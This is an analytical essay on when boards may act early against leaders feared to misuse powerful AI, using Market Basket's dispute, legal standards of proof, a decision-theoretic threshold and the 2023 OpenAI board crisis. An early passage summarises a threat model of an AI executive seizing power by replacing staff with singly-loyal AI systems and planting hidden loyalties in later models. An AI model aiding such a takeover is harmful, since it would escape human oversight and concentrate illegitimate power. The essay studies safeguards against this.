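# Acting early against a feared leader: evidence, legitimacy and written triggers

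## When to act against a leader who has not yet done harm

Preemptive removal means taking a leader out of office, or cutting the leader's powers, because others fear harm that has not yet happened. Legislatures have done this to presidents, and boards to company founders. The central case is newer. A director of a company that builds very powerful AI suspects that the chief executive will misuse it, perhaps to take control of institutions far outside the company, but this has not happened yet. The director can press for removal now, which may wreck an innocent person's career and damage a sound company, or wait for better evidence, which may arrive too late.

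*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, puts the heads of leading AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a seizure of power. It describes how a chief executive could replace employees with AI systems that obey one person, have those systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and restrict the strongest capabilities to a small group. These scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. They also have no precedent, so a worried director cannot use past cases to estimate how likely they are.

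The director can err by acting against a leader who would have done no harm (a wrongful removal) or by leaving in place a leader who then does the feared harm (a missed threat). The evidence threshold for a given step is how probable the feared harm must be, on the available evidence, before that step makes sense.

### Legality and legitimacy

Legality depends on whether those who acted had the formal power to do so. The board of a US company nearly always does. Massachusetts law (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 8.43*) lets a board remove any officer at any time, with or without cause. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, leaves the matter to each company's bylaws and board. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a Delaware case in which stockholders tried to dismiss a chief executive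 themselves. The court held that only the board could do that, and cited a bylaw that allowed removal "either with or without cause". A dismissed executive may still have a claim under an employment contract, as Lumen Learning's business-law textbook notes.

A dispute over Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores, showed in April 2026 how little a board needs to know before acting against a chief executive. Three outside directors had long been at odds with the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, over budgets, succession and his resistance to oversight. In spring 2025 two people told them that his lieutenants were preparing staff for a walkout. Then he paid employees $15 million in bonuses without asking the board. The directors suspended him with pay, ordered an investigation, and in September dismissed him without cause. One director conceded at trial that he had no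 way to judge the reports of a planned walkout and had not tried to verify them.

Vice Chancellor Laster (2026), in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, upheld both steps. Delaware courts test a corporate act for both legal power and fairness, and by trial nobody disputed the power. On fairness, Laster applied the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis and in good faith, and asks only whether their decision was rational. Laster answered the complaint that the board had relied on hearsay by saying that "the rules of evidence do not apply in business settings". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the ruling permits boards to act on credible risks before harm materialises. That seems right, though the rumours followed years of friction, and Laster was deciding whether the directors had acted in bad faith, not whether they had judged the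 danger correctly. The law therefore sets almost no evidence threshold for removing a chief executive.

A step against a leader is legitimate if the people whose cooperation is needed accept it as rightful. A legal step can fall far short of that, as the same company shows. In June 2014 an earlier board majority had fired Demoulas, officially citing his failure to provide information to the board and to appear before it. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, suppliers refused orders, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. By August the relatives behind the firing had agreed to sell their shares for $1.6 billion, and Demoulas returned as chief executive. Similarly, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had him back within a week.

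### Standards of proof

Company law supplies no useful threshold, so a director might borrow one from the standards of proof that courts and police use. Each standard names a level of certainty. The Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026) lists the American standards in order of certainty, starting with a bare hunch. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey in which 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, assigned a percentage to each of several standards.

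| Standard | What it requires | Judges' average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch | Suspicion with no particular facts behind it; too little for even a brief stop | not in the survey | not in the survey |
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that an officer can state, and rational inferences from them | 42% | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | A fair probability or substantial chance | 50% | 16.6 |
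| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | 54% | 5.4 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | 73% | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | The judge or jury is firmly convinced | 90% | 7.0 |

The judges disagreed widely about the lower standards of proof, which govern early action. They also put probable cause close to preponderance, although in law it demands less. The order of the standards is more useful than the judges' figures. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law generally requires less proof for milder intrusions, so an officer needs less evidence to pat down a suspect's coat than to make an arrest. A board can also choose between milder and more severe measures. Reversible measures short of removal, such as leave or suspended access, need less evidence than dismissal, which is why proposals for AI companies include them.

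### Deriving a threshold

The standards in the table mostly concern things that have already happened. For a future harm, one can work out the threshold from the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the leader will do the harm if left in place, *W* the cost of a wrongful removal and *M* the cost of a missed threat. Removal goes wrong when the leader was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Inaction goes wrong when the leader was dangerous, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Removal is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which rearranges to:

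*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a missed threat is nineteen times as bad as a wrongful removal (*W* = 1, *M* = 19), the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. These numbers, like all those assigned to leaders below, are illustrations, not estimates.

The legal scholar John Kaplan published an equivalent formula for criminal trials in 1967. If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the formula sets the threshold for conviction at a 91% probability of guilt. If acquitting a guilty person is ten times worse, the threshold falls to 9%. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) examines the formula's use for detaining people who might offend in future.

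A threshold of 5% will strike many people as outrageous. If a board removed every leader who stood exactly at that level, nineteen out of twenty would have been harmless. Jellema had the same problem with a hypothetical scheme for detaining repeat violent offenders for up to two years. Jellema's first estimates of the harm from each kind of error produced a threshold of about 10%, which seemed far too low. Jellema decided that these estimates had exaggerated the difference between the two errors, revised them, and ended near 50%. For a chief executive, some of this reasoning supports a lower threshold, because losing a post is less serious than losing two years of liberty, and a seizure of power is much worse than an assault. But reconsidering the estimates when the threshold looks wrong is still a useful check, because a frightened director can inflate *M* at will. If *M* is set at 999,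 the threshold drops to 0.1%, and almost any suspicion would be enough to justify removal.

People in different positions also disagree about how bad it is to act needlessly or to fail to act. Jellema reports a study of restraints in psychiatric hospitals, in which researchers asked how many failures to restrain a dangerous patient would be as bad as one needless restraint. The median former patient said 141, while the median doctor thought a failure to restrain was seven times as bad as a needless restraint. Under the formula, those answers give thresholds of about 99% and 12.5%. Founders and outside directors might well differ as much.

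Critics of Kaplan, starting with Laurence Tribe in 1971, objected that correct decisions also have good and bad effects. Removing a leader who really was dangerous still causes turmoil. If the harm from that turmoil is *C*, the threshold becomes *W* / (*W* + *M* − *C*), and a *C* of 0.5 raises it only from 5% to 5.1%. The objection matters when the two errors are similarly harmful, and much less when the feared harm is far greater than the other harms.

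A more serious omission is that the formula assumes the removal works. Market Basket's in 2014 did not. Let *s* be the probability that the removal holds, and *F* the cost of a failed attempt: the disruption, the departure of the directors who tried, a leader who comes back stronger and warier. With probability *s* the board bears only the risk of having been wrong, (1 − *p*) × *W*. With probability 1 − *s* it pays *F* and still has the leader, so it faces *p* × *M* as well. Setting the total against the cost of doing nothing gives:

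*p* > [*W* + *F*(1 − *s*)/*s*] / (*W* + *M*)

If *W* = 1 and *M* = 19 as before, a failed attempt is twice as bad as a wrongful removal (*F* = 2), and the removal has an even chance of holding (*s* = 0.5), the threshold is 3/20, or 15%, three times the earlier figure. It is 7.5% at *s* = 0.8 and 35% at *s* = 0.25. If *s* is below about 9.5%, even certainty about the leader's intentions would not justify the attempt.

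Legitimacy therefore belongs in the calculation from the start. A board whose staff, investors and customers will accept its decision has a high *s* and can act on weaker evidence than a board that expects a revolt. This does reward popularity, since a beloved leader is harder to remove at any level of danger, but the formula only describes that advantage.

### What a suspicious act proves

Directors need an estimate of the risk to compare with the threshold. Suppose that 2% of chief executives in a position to seize power with AI would try, and that 60% of those who would try give the board evasive answers, compared with 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 such leaders, 20 would try to seize power, and 12 of them would be evasive. Of the other 980, 196 would be evasive. Seeing evasive answers should therefore raise a director's estimate that the leader would try from 2% to 12 in 208, or about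 5.8%.

That probability would be just above the 5% threshold and well below 15%. It is also sensitive to the share of harmless leaders who are evasive. If that share is 30% and the dangerous leaders are unchanged, the evasive group includes 294 harmless leaders and 12 dangerous ones, so the probability is 12 in 306, or about 3.9%.

The likelihood ratio compares how often a sign appears when the fear is true with how often it appears when the fear is false. It was three in the first version and two in the second. Kaplow (2024) argues that likelihood ratios can clarify a broad range of legal standards, and notes that they are far more familiar in medicine than in law. A director needs a ratio of nearly nine to raise the probability that the fear is true from 2% to 15%.

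Common faults are poor evidence that a leader plans to seize power, because so many executives with no such plan share them. Demoulas told his directors that the company had only one boss, stopped giving them budgets once a loan no longer obliged him to, and left his sisters' letters unanswered, but nobody supposes that he meant to overthrow a government. Such conduct can be a good reason to dismiss a chief executive, because it is direct evidence of a refusal to accept oversight. Collecting more examples doesn't do much to show a planned seizure of power, since ten evasive answers may all come from one habit.

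A rarer act can be stronger evidence than a common one. One example is a secret order that exempts one person's commands from a model's safeguards. If 30% of dangerous leaders and 1% of others would give such an order, most dangerous leaders would never show this sign, but seeing it once would raise the probability that a leader is dangerous from 2% to about 38%.

The 2% starting figure is the weakest number here. The first example would end at 2.9% if it started from 1%, and at 13.6% if it started from 5%. Jellema describes how some American civil commitment laws deal with such doubts by adding a second test, which requires the court to find beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is likely to do harm. A researcher calculated that one instrument for predicting reoffending had to forecast a risk of 65% before one could be 90% confident that the true risk exceeded 50%. That method depends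 on error rates from past cases, and there are none for would-be usurpers at AI companies. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin objects to two-part tests for a different reason, arguing that they make a low standard look like a high one.

### Why the evidence stays poor

If a leader is stopped before doing harm, no one can check afterward whether the harm would have happened. After the dismissal of Demoulas at Market Basket, Laster wrote, "we will never know if another path might have been better". Investigators concluded that Demoulas had condoned a plan for a walkout and had more likely orchestrated it. But they came from the law firm that the directors had already hired as their own counsel, and the plan they described was for a walkout if he was dismissed, so it cannot show what he would have done if the board had left him alone. Early action can also provoke conduct that is then used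 as evidence against the leader. Demoulas fought his suspension with a publicity campaign, which the directors counted among their reasons for dismissing him. He argued in court that the suspension had left him no choice.

Those who act may also gain from acting. Demoulas claimed that the directors were protecting their own seats and serving his sisters, who controlled most of the votes. One of the two reports about a walkout came from a nephew who, according to Demoulas, wanted to rise in the company. After a trial, Laster rejected the charge of bad faith and found that the directors knew who their informant was and could weigh his reliability. A self-interested warning may still be true, but it is weaker evidence, because a person who gains from raising an alarm might raise it whether or not the threat is real.

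Waiting can improve thin evidence, and sometimes it is the right choice, but the chance to act may pass. Forethought warns that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Such a leader could presumably also replace directors, move loyal people into key posts and restrict what the board sees, all of which lower *s*, the chance that removal holds. Suppose a director puts the danger at 8% when *s* is 80%. The threshold is 7.5%, so there is a case for acting. A year later the evidence is much better and the danger looks like 20%, but *s* has fallen to 25% and the threshold has risen to 35%. The danger is now below the threshold, so the case for acting is weaker even though the evidence is better. If a leader has no means of becoming harder to remove, *s* does not fall, and the only risk in waiting is that the harm happens in the meantime.

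### Agreeing where the line is

Whether a removal holds depends mostly on how other people respond, and each person's response depends on the others'. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights against a ruler as a coordination problem. A ruler needs the cooperation of enough citizens to stay in power and must give way if they withdraw it together, but a citizen who resists alone suffers for it and changes nothing. Each will therefore resist only if the others seem likely to. Citizens have different interests and different ideas of what counts as a violation, and a ruler can exploit this by wronging some while keeping the rest content. People can resist together only if they agree on which acts cross the line, and Weingast thinks such agreement is hard to reach without a central device, such as a constitution. Once people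 agree on the line and will defend it, it becomes self-enforcing, because the ruler does better by respecting it.

Employees deciding whether to follow a board or a dismissed founder are in much the same position. If the board's reason for the dismissal is vague, each employee has to guess what the leader did and how colleagues will react. A trigger, meaning an event or finding agreed in advance that permits or requires a specified step, would remove some of this guesswork. It would have to be more exact than ordinary language tends to be. Jellema cites an experiment in which instructions using "very likely" produced essentially the same verdicts as instructions using "extremely likely", and a survey in which judges' thresholds for short-term psychiatric commitment ranged from 1% to 56%. Slobogin argues that a standard for preventive measures should specify the kind of harm and the period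 in which it might occur, and should require that no milder measure would be enough.

Shared lines have drawbacks. A careful leader can stop just short of one, and people can also coordinate in the leader's favor. In 2014, Market Basket's staff acted together to bring back their chief executive.

People who object to an early removal often call it a coup, but political scientists use the word more strictly. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. It need not involve violence, and it counts as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne exclude lawful pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to step down in 2008.

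A valid board vote does not meet this definition, because it is lawful and a company is not a state. This is true even if the board acts quickly and in secret. The directors of Market Basket met without the chief executive's ally on the board and hired three public relations firms before the chief executive knew of any suspension, but they acted within their powers. Even a chief executive who used AI to overthrow a government might fall outside the definition, unless someone within the state took part. Forethought uses the word "coup" more broadly.

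The parties' own descriptions do little to show whether a removal was a coup or legitimate. Powell and Thyne observe that coup leaders almost always claim to be promoting democracy, and that governments have reason to invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression. In companies, "coup" is a loose word for a sudden ouster, and the people who use it are usually complaining that the board gave no warning or no convincing reason. A board cannot answer these complaints about legitimacy by pointing to its bylaws.

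## OpenAI, 2023: the evidence the directors had

On November 16, 2023, four directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, signed a document dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman. They told him the next day. Outsiders knew little about the directors' evidence until Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and paid for much of its early work, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned the main participants under oath in 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard much of their testimony in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his board.

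All the witnesses gave their accounts after the firing had failed, and some had money or a reputation at stake. Their current view of the evidence is therefore a separate matter from what evidence the directors had in November 2023.

### What the board was for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it later created a business to attract investors, the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The directors' duty was to the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits humanity. They could dismiss a chief executive for the sake of that mission even if investors lost money. Tasha McCauley, one of the four, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed (reported in The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

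Six people sat on the board that November. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever ran the company. The other three directors, who did not work there, were McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy; and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. With Sutskever, these outside directors had four of the six votes, enough for a majority.

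### What the directors could check for themselves

*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reprints a passage of McCauley's deposition in which she agreed that six incidents had counted against Altman. The directors could have learned of several of these incidents without an executive telling them.

One piece of evidence concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Toner later learned the committee had approved only one. This was strong evidence, because Altman had made a specific statement to the directors about safety and Toner could check it. The error made the company look more careful than it had been, though a busy executive might misremember which of three features a committee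 had approved, and no security crisis followed.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's clearance, and the directors did not hear about it from Altman. The breach was Microsoft's, but the complaint against Altman was that he had many chances to mention it and did not.

The directors learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from outside the company. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being told little, and she concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, said that the entire board had voiced extreme concern. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children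 with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point. This evidence is limited because keeping quiet is different from lying. The directors also kept working with Altman for another year.

The directors learned by accident that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million. Founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it was fair to OpenAI's own investors, and the ownership came out in the replies when he emailed the board to find out. Altman counted as an independent director on the basis that he had no financial interest in OpenAI, and he had not disclosed that he owned the fund. He said that he did not benefit from it. If that is right, his ownership was a legal formality and his fault was not mentioning it, which still mattered because the directors depended on his own account of his interests. Tech Brew's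 *Altman's day in court* reported that he admitted in court in 2026 to also having an indirect stake in OpenAI through the startup incubator Y Combinator, but that admission could not have been among the directors' reasons in 2023.

Other disputes were about who should sit on the board. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora's product Poe offered chatbots built on other companies' models. The board had recently discussed such conflicts in detail and decided that a conflict was disqualifying if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora did not do. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason for removing D'Angelo. Toner then persuaded Altman by phone to talk to D'Angelo first. She later found that Altman had never tried to settle the problem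 with D'Angelo, and had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to take oversight seriously. That is her interpretation of their motives, but D'Angelo could confirm for himself that the promised conversation had not happened.

The remaining board disputes are weaker evidence. Toner said that Altman stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board and put forward people with commercial startup experience instead. But a chief executive may honestly believe that a board needs business experience. Altman also proposed a campaign donation of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a politician he still expected to rejoin the board. Toner took this to show total disregard for the board's independence. But Altman raised the idea with the directors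 and dropped it after three of them objected, which looks much like oversight working.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman objected, and so did Sutskever. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (testimony given October 1, 2025), Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her or asking her to leave. If Altman had only argued that Toner should go, this would have been an ordinary board disagreement.

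The directors also believed that Altman had misrepresented McCauley's views. According to McCauley, he falsely claimed she had said that Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley knew what she had and had not said, so this evidence did not depend on anyone's interpretation of a meeting between executives, though she presumably still needed another person's word for what Altman had claimed. Toner was also voting on the dismissal of a man who had wanted her off the board, which gave her a reason to remove him before he could remove her. A false report of one director's opinion to another works only until the two compare notes, as the directors did in the autumn of 2023.

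### The Sutskever memo and Murati's evidence

Toner testified that the move to dismiss Altman started when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. Sutskever then talked to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. In response, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On the first page he wrote that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever wanted the board to dismiss Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

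Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, though he said "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not been feasible. At the trial he went further and said he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). On either account, he had reached a view of Altman well before he assembled the memo, and people who have already reached a view tend to notice evidence that supports it. By his own account, he was also among the people Altman had undermined. Money is a poor explanation for his vote, since a crisis might have reduced the value of his roughly $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares.

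Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and many of the stories, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, which he used to run, for similar behavior. That claim had passed from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, to Murati, then to Sutskever, and then to the directors. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo described. He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati.

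Some of the memo rested on what Sutskever had seen. He wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Other entries would not strike most people as misconduct. Before leaving to found Anthropic, Dario Amodei had demanded to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these demands unfair, but he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Altman's failure to answer was at worst indecisive, and the events were years old.

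Murati is the more important witness because she was close to what she described. In September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints, apparently shared with Altman, in which she blamed constant panic and shifting priorities for chaos in the company and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes her as saying that her concerns were "completely management related". She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive. But she also said she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Sutskever remembers discussing Altman's removal with her "for a long time". The two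 accounts can both be true if she discussed the removal without favoring it, but the directors needed to know whether she favored it. Much of their documentary evidence came from Murati, who, by her own later account, did not think it justified the dismissal.

### The disputed safety review

The most serious item Murati supplied concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release in 2023. She testified that Altman told her the legal department had said the model did not need to go before the safety board, which reviewed new models. She then asked Jason Kwon, who headed the department. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* quotes her as saying that what Kwon and Altman were saying was "not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she answered no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's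 Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

The directors had more than Murati's word about this episode. They saw screenshots, including a reply in which Kwon wrote that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. But they did not have Kwon's or Altman's account of any conversation between the two, and an impatient executive can mistake a lawyer's hedged advice for permission. Sutskever listed the episode as a lie without speaking to Kwon. He later admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but said in his deposition that "back then, I thought I knew it."

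Accounts of what happened next also differ. Murati made sure that the model went before the safety board anyway, according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a review, and put this version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer assumes that the lawyer's version is true, but it explains why directors would care about a false statement that caused no accident. If Altman invented a legal clearance for one model, he might do the same for another that needed the review.

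Sutskever said in 2025 that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He conceded this to OpenAI's lawyer while he still owned OpenAI shares and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. It is still a fair criticism of his evidence, because some of the checks he skipped would have taken one conversation each.

### Acting on a pattern

Toner testified that the directors had "no one single cause" and used the phrase "a pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", meaning resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries senior staff brought to the board.

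The case for acting on a pattern of incidents starts from how little part-time directors see. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo knew the company mostly through what its executives told them. Any one false or missing report has a harmless explanation, such as a lapse of memory or a misunderstood lawyer, so a board that judges each incident separately will never act. But directors cannot do their job if they have to verify everything they hear, and McCauley said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Innocent explanations for each incident would not solve this problem, because a board also cannot oversee a chief executive who is often wrong by accident.

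Repeated lapses are poor evidence that a chief executive plans to seize power, but they are much better evidence of whether the board can rely on that person, because reliability is a matter of habit.

The six incidents were weaker evidence together than a simple calculation would suggest. If each had a 70% chance of being innocent, and the explanations were unrelated, the chance that all six were innocent would be about 12%. But the six were picked out of a year or more of dealings with a chief executive whom some directors already distrusted. A similar search would turn up awkward episodes about many executives, and the directors had no count of the occasions on which Altman had reported fully and accurately.

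The case against the directors is mainly about procedure. Much of the material came from two executives, one of whom was largely repeating the other, and nobody asked Altman to answer it before the vote. He might have had a document or an explanation that made two or three of the incidents look different. Murati herself said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". The directors could reply that they had tried talking to him. In April 2023 Toner had accepted Altman's assurance about D'Angelo, and Altman had not done what he promised. The directors could reasonably discount his answers after that, but his broken promise was a poor reason for not speaking to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon.

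Without the evidence that depended on Murati or Sutskever, the directors still had a smaller case. Altman had told the board that three features were approved when only one was, had let it find out about ChatGPT from the internet, had not disclosed that he owned the startup fund, and had broken a promise about a fellow director. Together these are decent evidence that the board could not rely on what he told it. The directors had much less evidence that others at OpenAI had begun to copy him and that a culture of lying had spread, a broader charge that reached McCauley through other people's reports.

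### Altman's account

Altman rejected the testimony that depicted him as dishonest. He told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, and he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not. When the lawyer asked whether business associates had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say so. Altman's lawyers complained to the court of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

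Altman gave a more useful explanation in an interview, where he attributed the criticism to a tendency to avoid conflict too much, especially early in his career. This fits much of the evidence. Someone who avoids conflict might well tell two researchers what each wants to hear, leave Amodei's demands unanswered, or complain to D'Angelo about Anthropic's models when he had agreed to raise something harder. It fits the statement about three approved features less well, and the startup fund hardly at all. The explanation also supports part of the directors' case, because a board can't oversee a company if it hears only what is comfortable.

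After the release of Sutskever's deposition, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, defended Altman as no more flawed than anyone and more virtuous than most. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this defense in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* and disagrees, writing that Altman has a severe problem with lying even by the standards of his peers. Mowshowitz still rates him well above a generic replacement as head of OpenAI. A board deciding whether to dismiss someone has to make that comparison too, and Sutskever's testimony suggests that a replacement might not be much better. He said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be good at the ways of power, and that choosing such a person will be like choosing between politicians.

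### Dishonesty, bad management or danger

The directors' best evidence was of Altman's dishonesty toward the board, because they could check specific statements and omissions. They also had plenty of evidence of bad management, which took up much of the memo and all of Murati's complaint. Mowshowitz concludes that the attempt to remove Altman was mostly about ordinary business problems and was not motivated by AI safety.

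Danger from AI was at least part of why some of the directors thought the lying mattered. During the crisis Murati texted Altman that the directors did not want his "hand on agi". Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, and McCauley said that "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". But their evidence of danger was thin. None of the six incidents involved an attempt to seize power, or the release of a model that Altman knew to be harmful.

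The dishonesty mattered for safety because AI models are hard to test. Toner called making them "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. If no test can establish whether a model is safe, a board has to rely on honest reports of which safety reviews took place and what they found. A chief executive who misreports those reviews removes the board's main protection, whatever he intends.

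On this reasoning, the directors could ask whether their oversight had already failed, a question on which they had real evidence, instead of having to predict what Altman would do with AGI. The removal was then only partly preemptive. Oversight had already been damaged, and the directors would not tolerate that because they feared harm to the world. They could apply a standard such as "more likely than not" to whether oversight had failed, whereas nobody in 2023 could put a defensible probability on Altman misusing a technology that did not yet exist. The argument still has a gap, because failed oversight is first a reason to repair oversight. The directors had tried to add independent members but had reached a deadlock for which they partly blamed Altman. They could also have demanded the safety committee's records directly or required notice before every launch.

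### Why they kept it secret

Sutskever sent the memo to the outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not send it to Altman, because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Some of the material consisted of photographs taken with a phone, apparently to leave no trace on company devices.

The fear had some basis. Altman had tried to move D'Angelo off the board in April, and Toner's seat was in question by October. The majority was also new and could easily have been lost. Sutskever said that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a run of departures had brought this about. If Toner had left and an ally of Altman had taken her seat, the four-to-two majority would have become a three-to-three tie. If the directors had waited for better evidence, they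 might therefore have lost the votes they needed to act on it.

The main drawback of secrecy was that it limited the directors' evidence. Any witness they approached might have warned Altman, which discouraged the interviews that would have tested the memo. Secrecy also kept them from finding out how the staff would react. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", but most of them soon threatened to leave. The directors had counted the board's votes with some care but had made little attempt to estimate whether the removal would last.

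Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had been thinking about the step for at least a year, so the rushed part came between collecting the documents and the vote. Four directors could have voted that Friday to put Altman on paid leave. Lawyers could then have questioned Kwon and the others openly, with Altman free to reply. Market Basket's directors did this to Demoulas in 2025, and he responded with a publicity campaign, so leave might have set off much the same revolt at OpenAI. But an investigation would already have been under way, and the directors could still have reversed their decision.

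## OpenAI, 2023: the reason given and the charge of a coup

OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal in a post on its website on Friday, November 17. It said the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the directors' work, and that they no longer had confidence in him (OpenAI, 2023). Over the next five days, staff, investors and Altman himself asked what he had done. Murati, whom OpenAI had named interim chief executive in the post, was one of the few people to get a long answer.

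### What the announcement left out

The directors described a habit without identifying any statement that Altman had made or withheld, or giving a date or subject. "Consistently" suggests several occasions, and not being "candid" could mean anything from lying to failing to volunteer information. The only consequence they mentioned was the effect on their own work. A reader could not tell whether a product was unsafe, money had gone missing, or the directors simply felt left out. The directors reported a conclusion but did not say who had reviewed what, or whether Altman had had a chance to reply.

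The rest of the post made the reason for Altman's removal less clear. The directors thanked him for his many contributions, although they also hinted that he had been dishonest. They restated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all humanity, which encouraged people to suspect a safety emergency. They wrote more sentences about Murati's qualifications than about Altman's failings, leaving readers to accept the decision largely because of her reputation. They expected a "seamless transition" and wrote that Brockman would keep his job while losing the chairmanship, but he resigned the same day.

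### Five days in November

According to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, the directors told Murati by video on Thursday evening of their decision to remove Altman. She agreed to become interim CEO and said she was confident she could explain the change to the other executives and to Microsoft. The next day, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas, where he was attending a motor race, and Sutskever told him he was out. The staff met about two hours after the announcement. Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific incident had led to the decision. Sutskever replied that he could not give details and told people to reread the announcement.

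Altman testified that the directors refused to explain the decision to him either, and would say only that he had not been consistently candid, as Robertson and colleagues reported from the courtroom. He says he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop it.

That evening SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were leaving along with Brockman. They included Pachocki, the director of research, and Aleksander Madry, who headed a team that evaluated risks from AI. Madry's departure was a bad sign for the directors, because someone whose job was to assess those risks was more likely than other staff to accept a dismissal made for the sake of safety.

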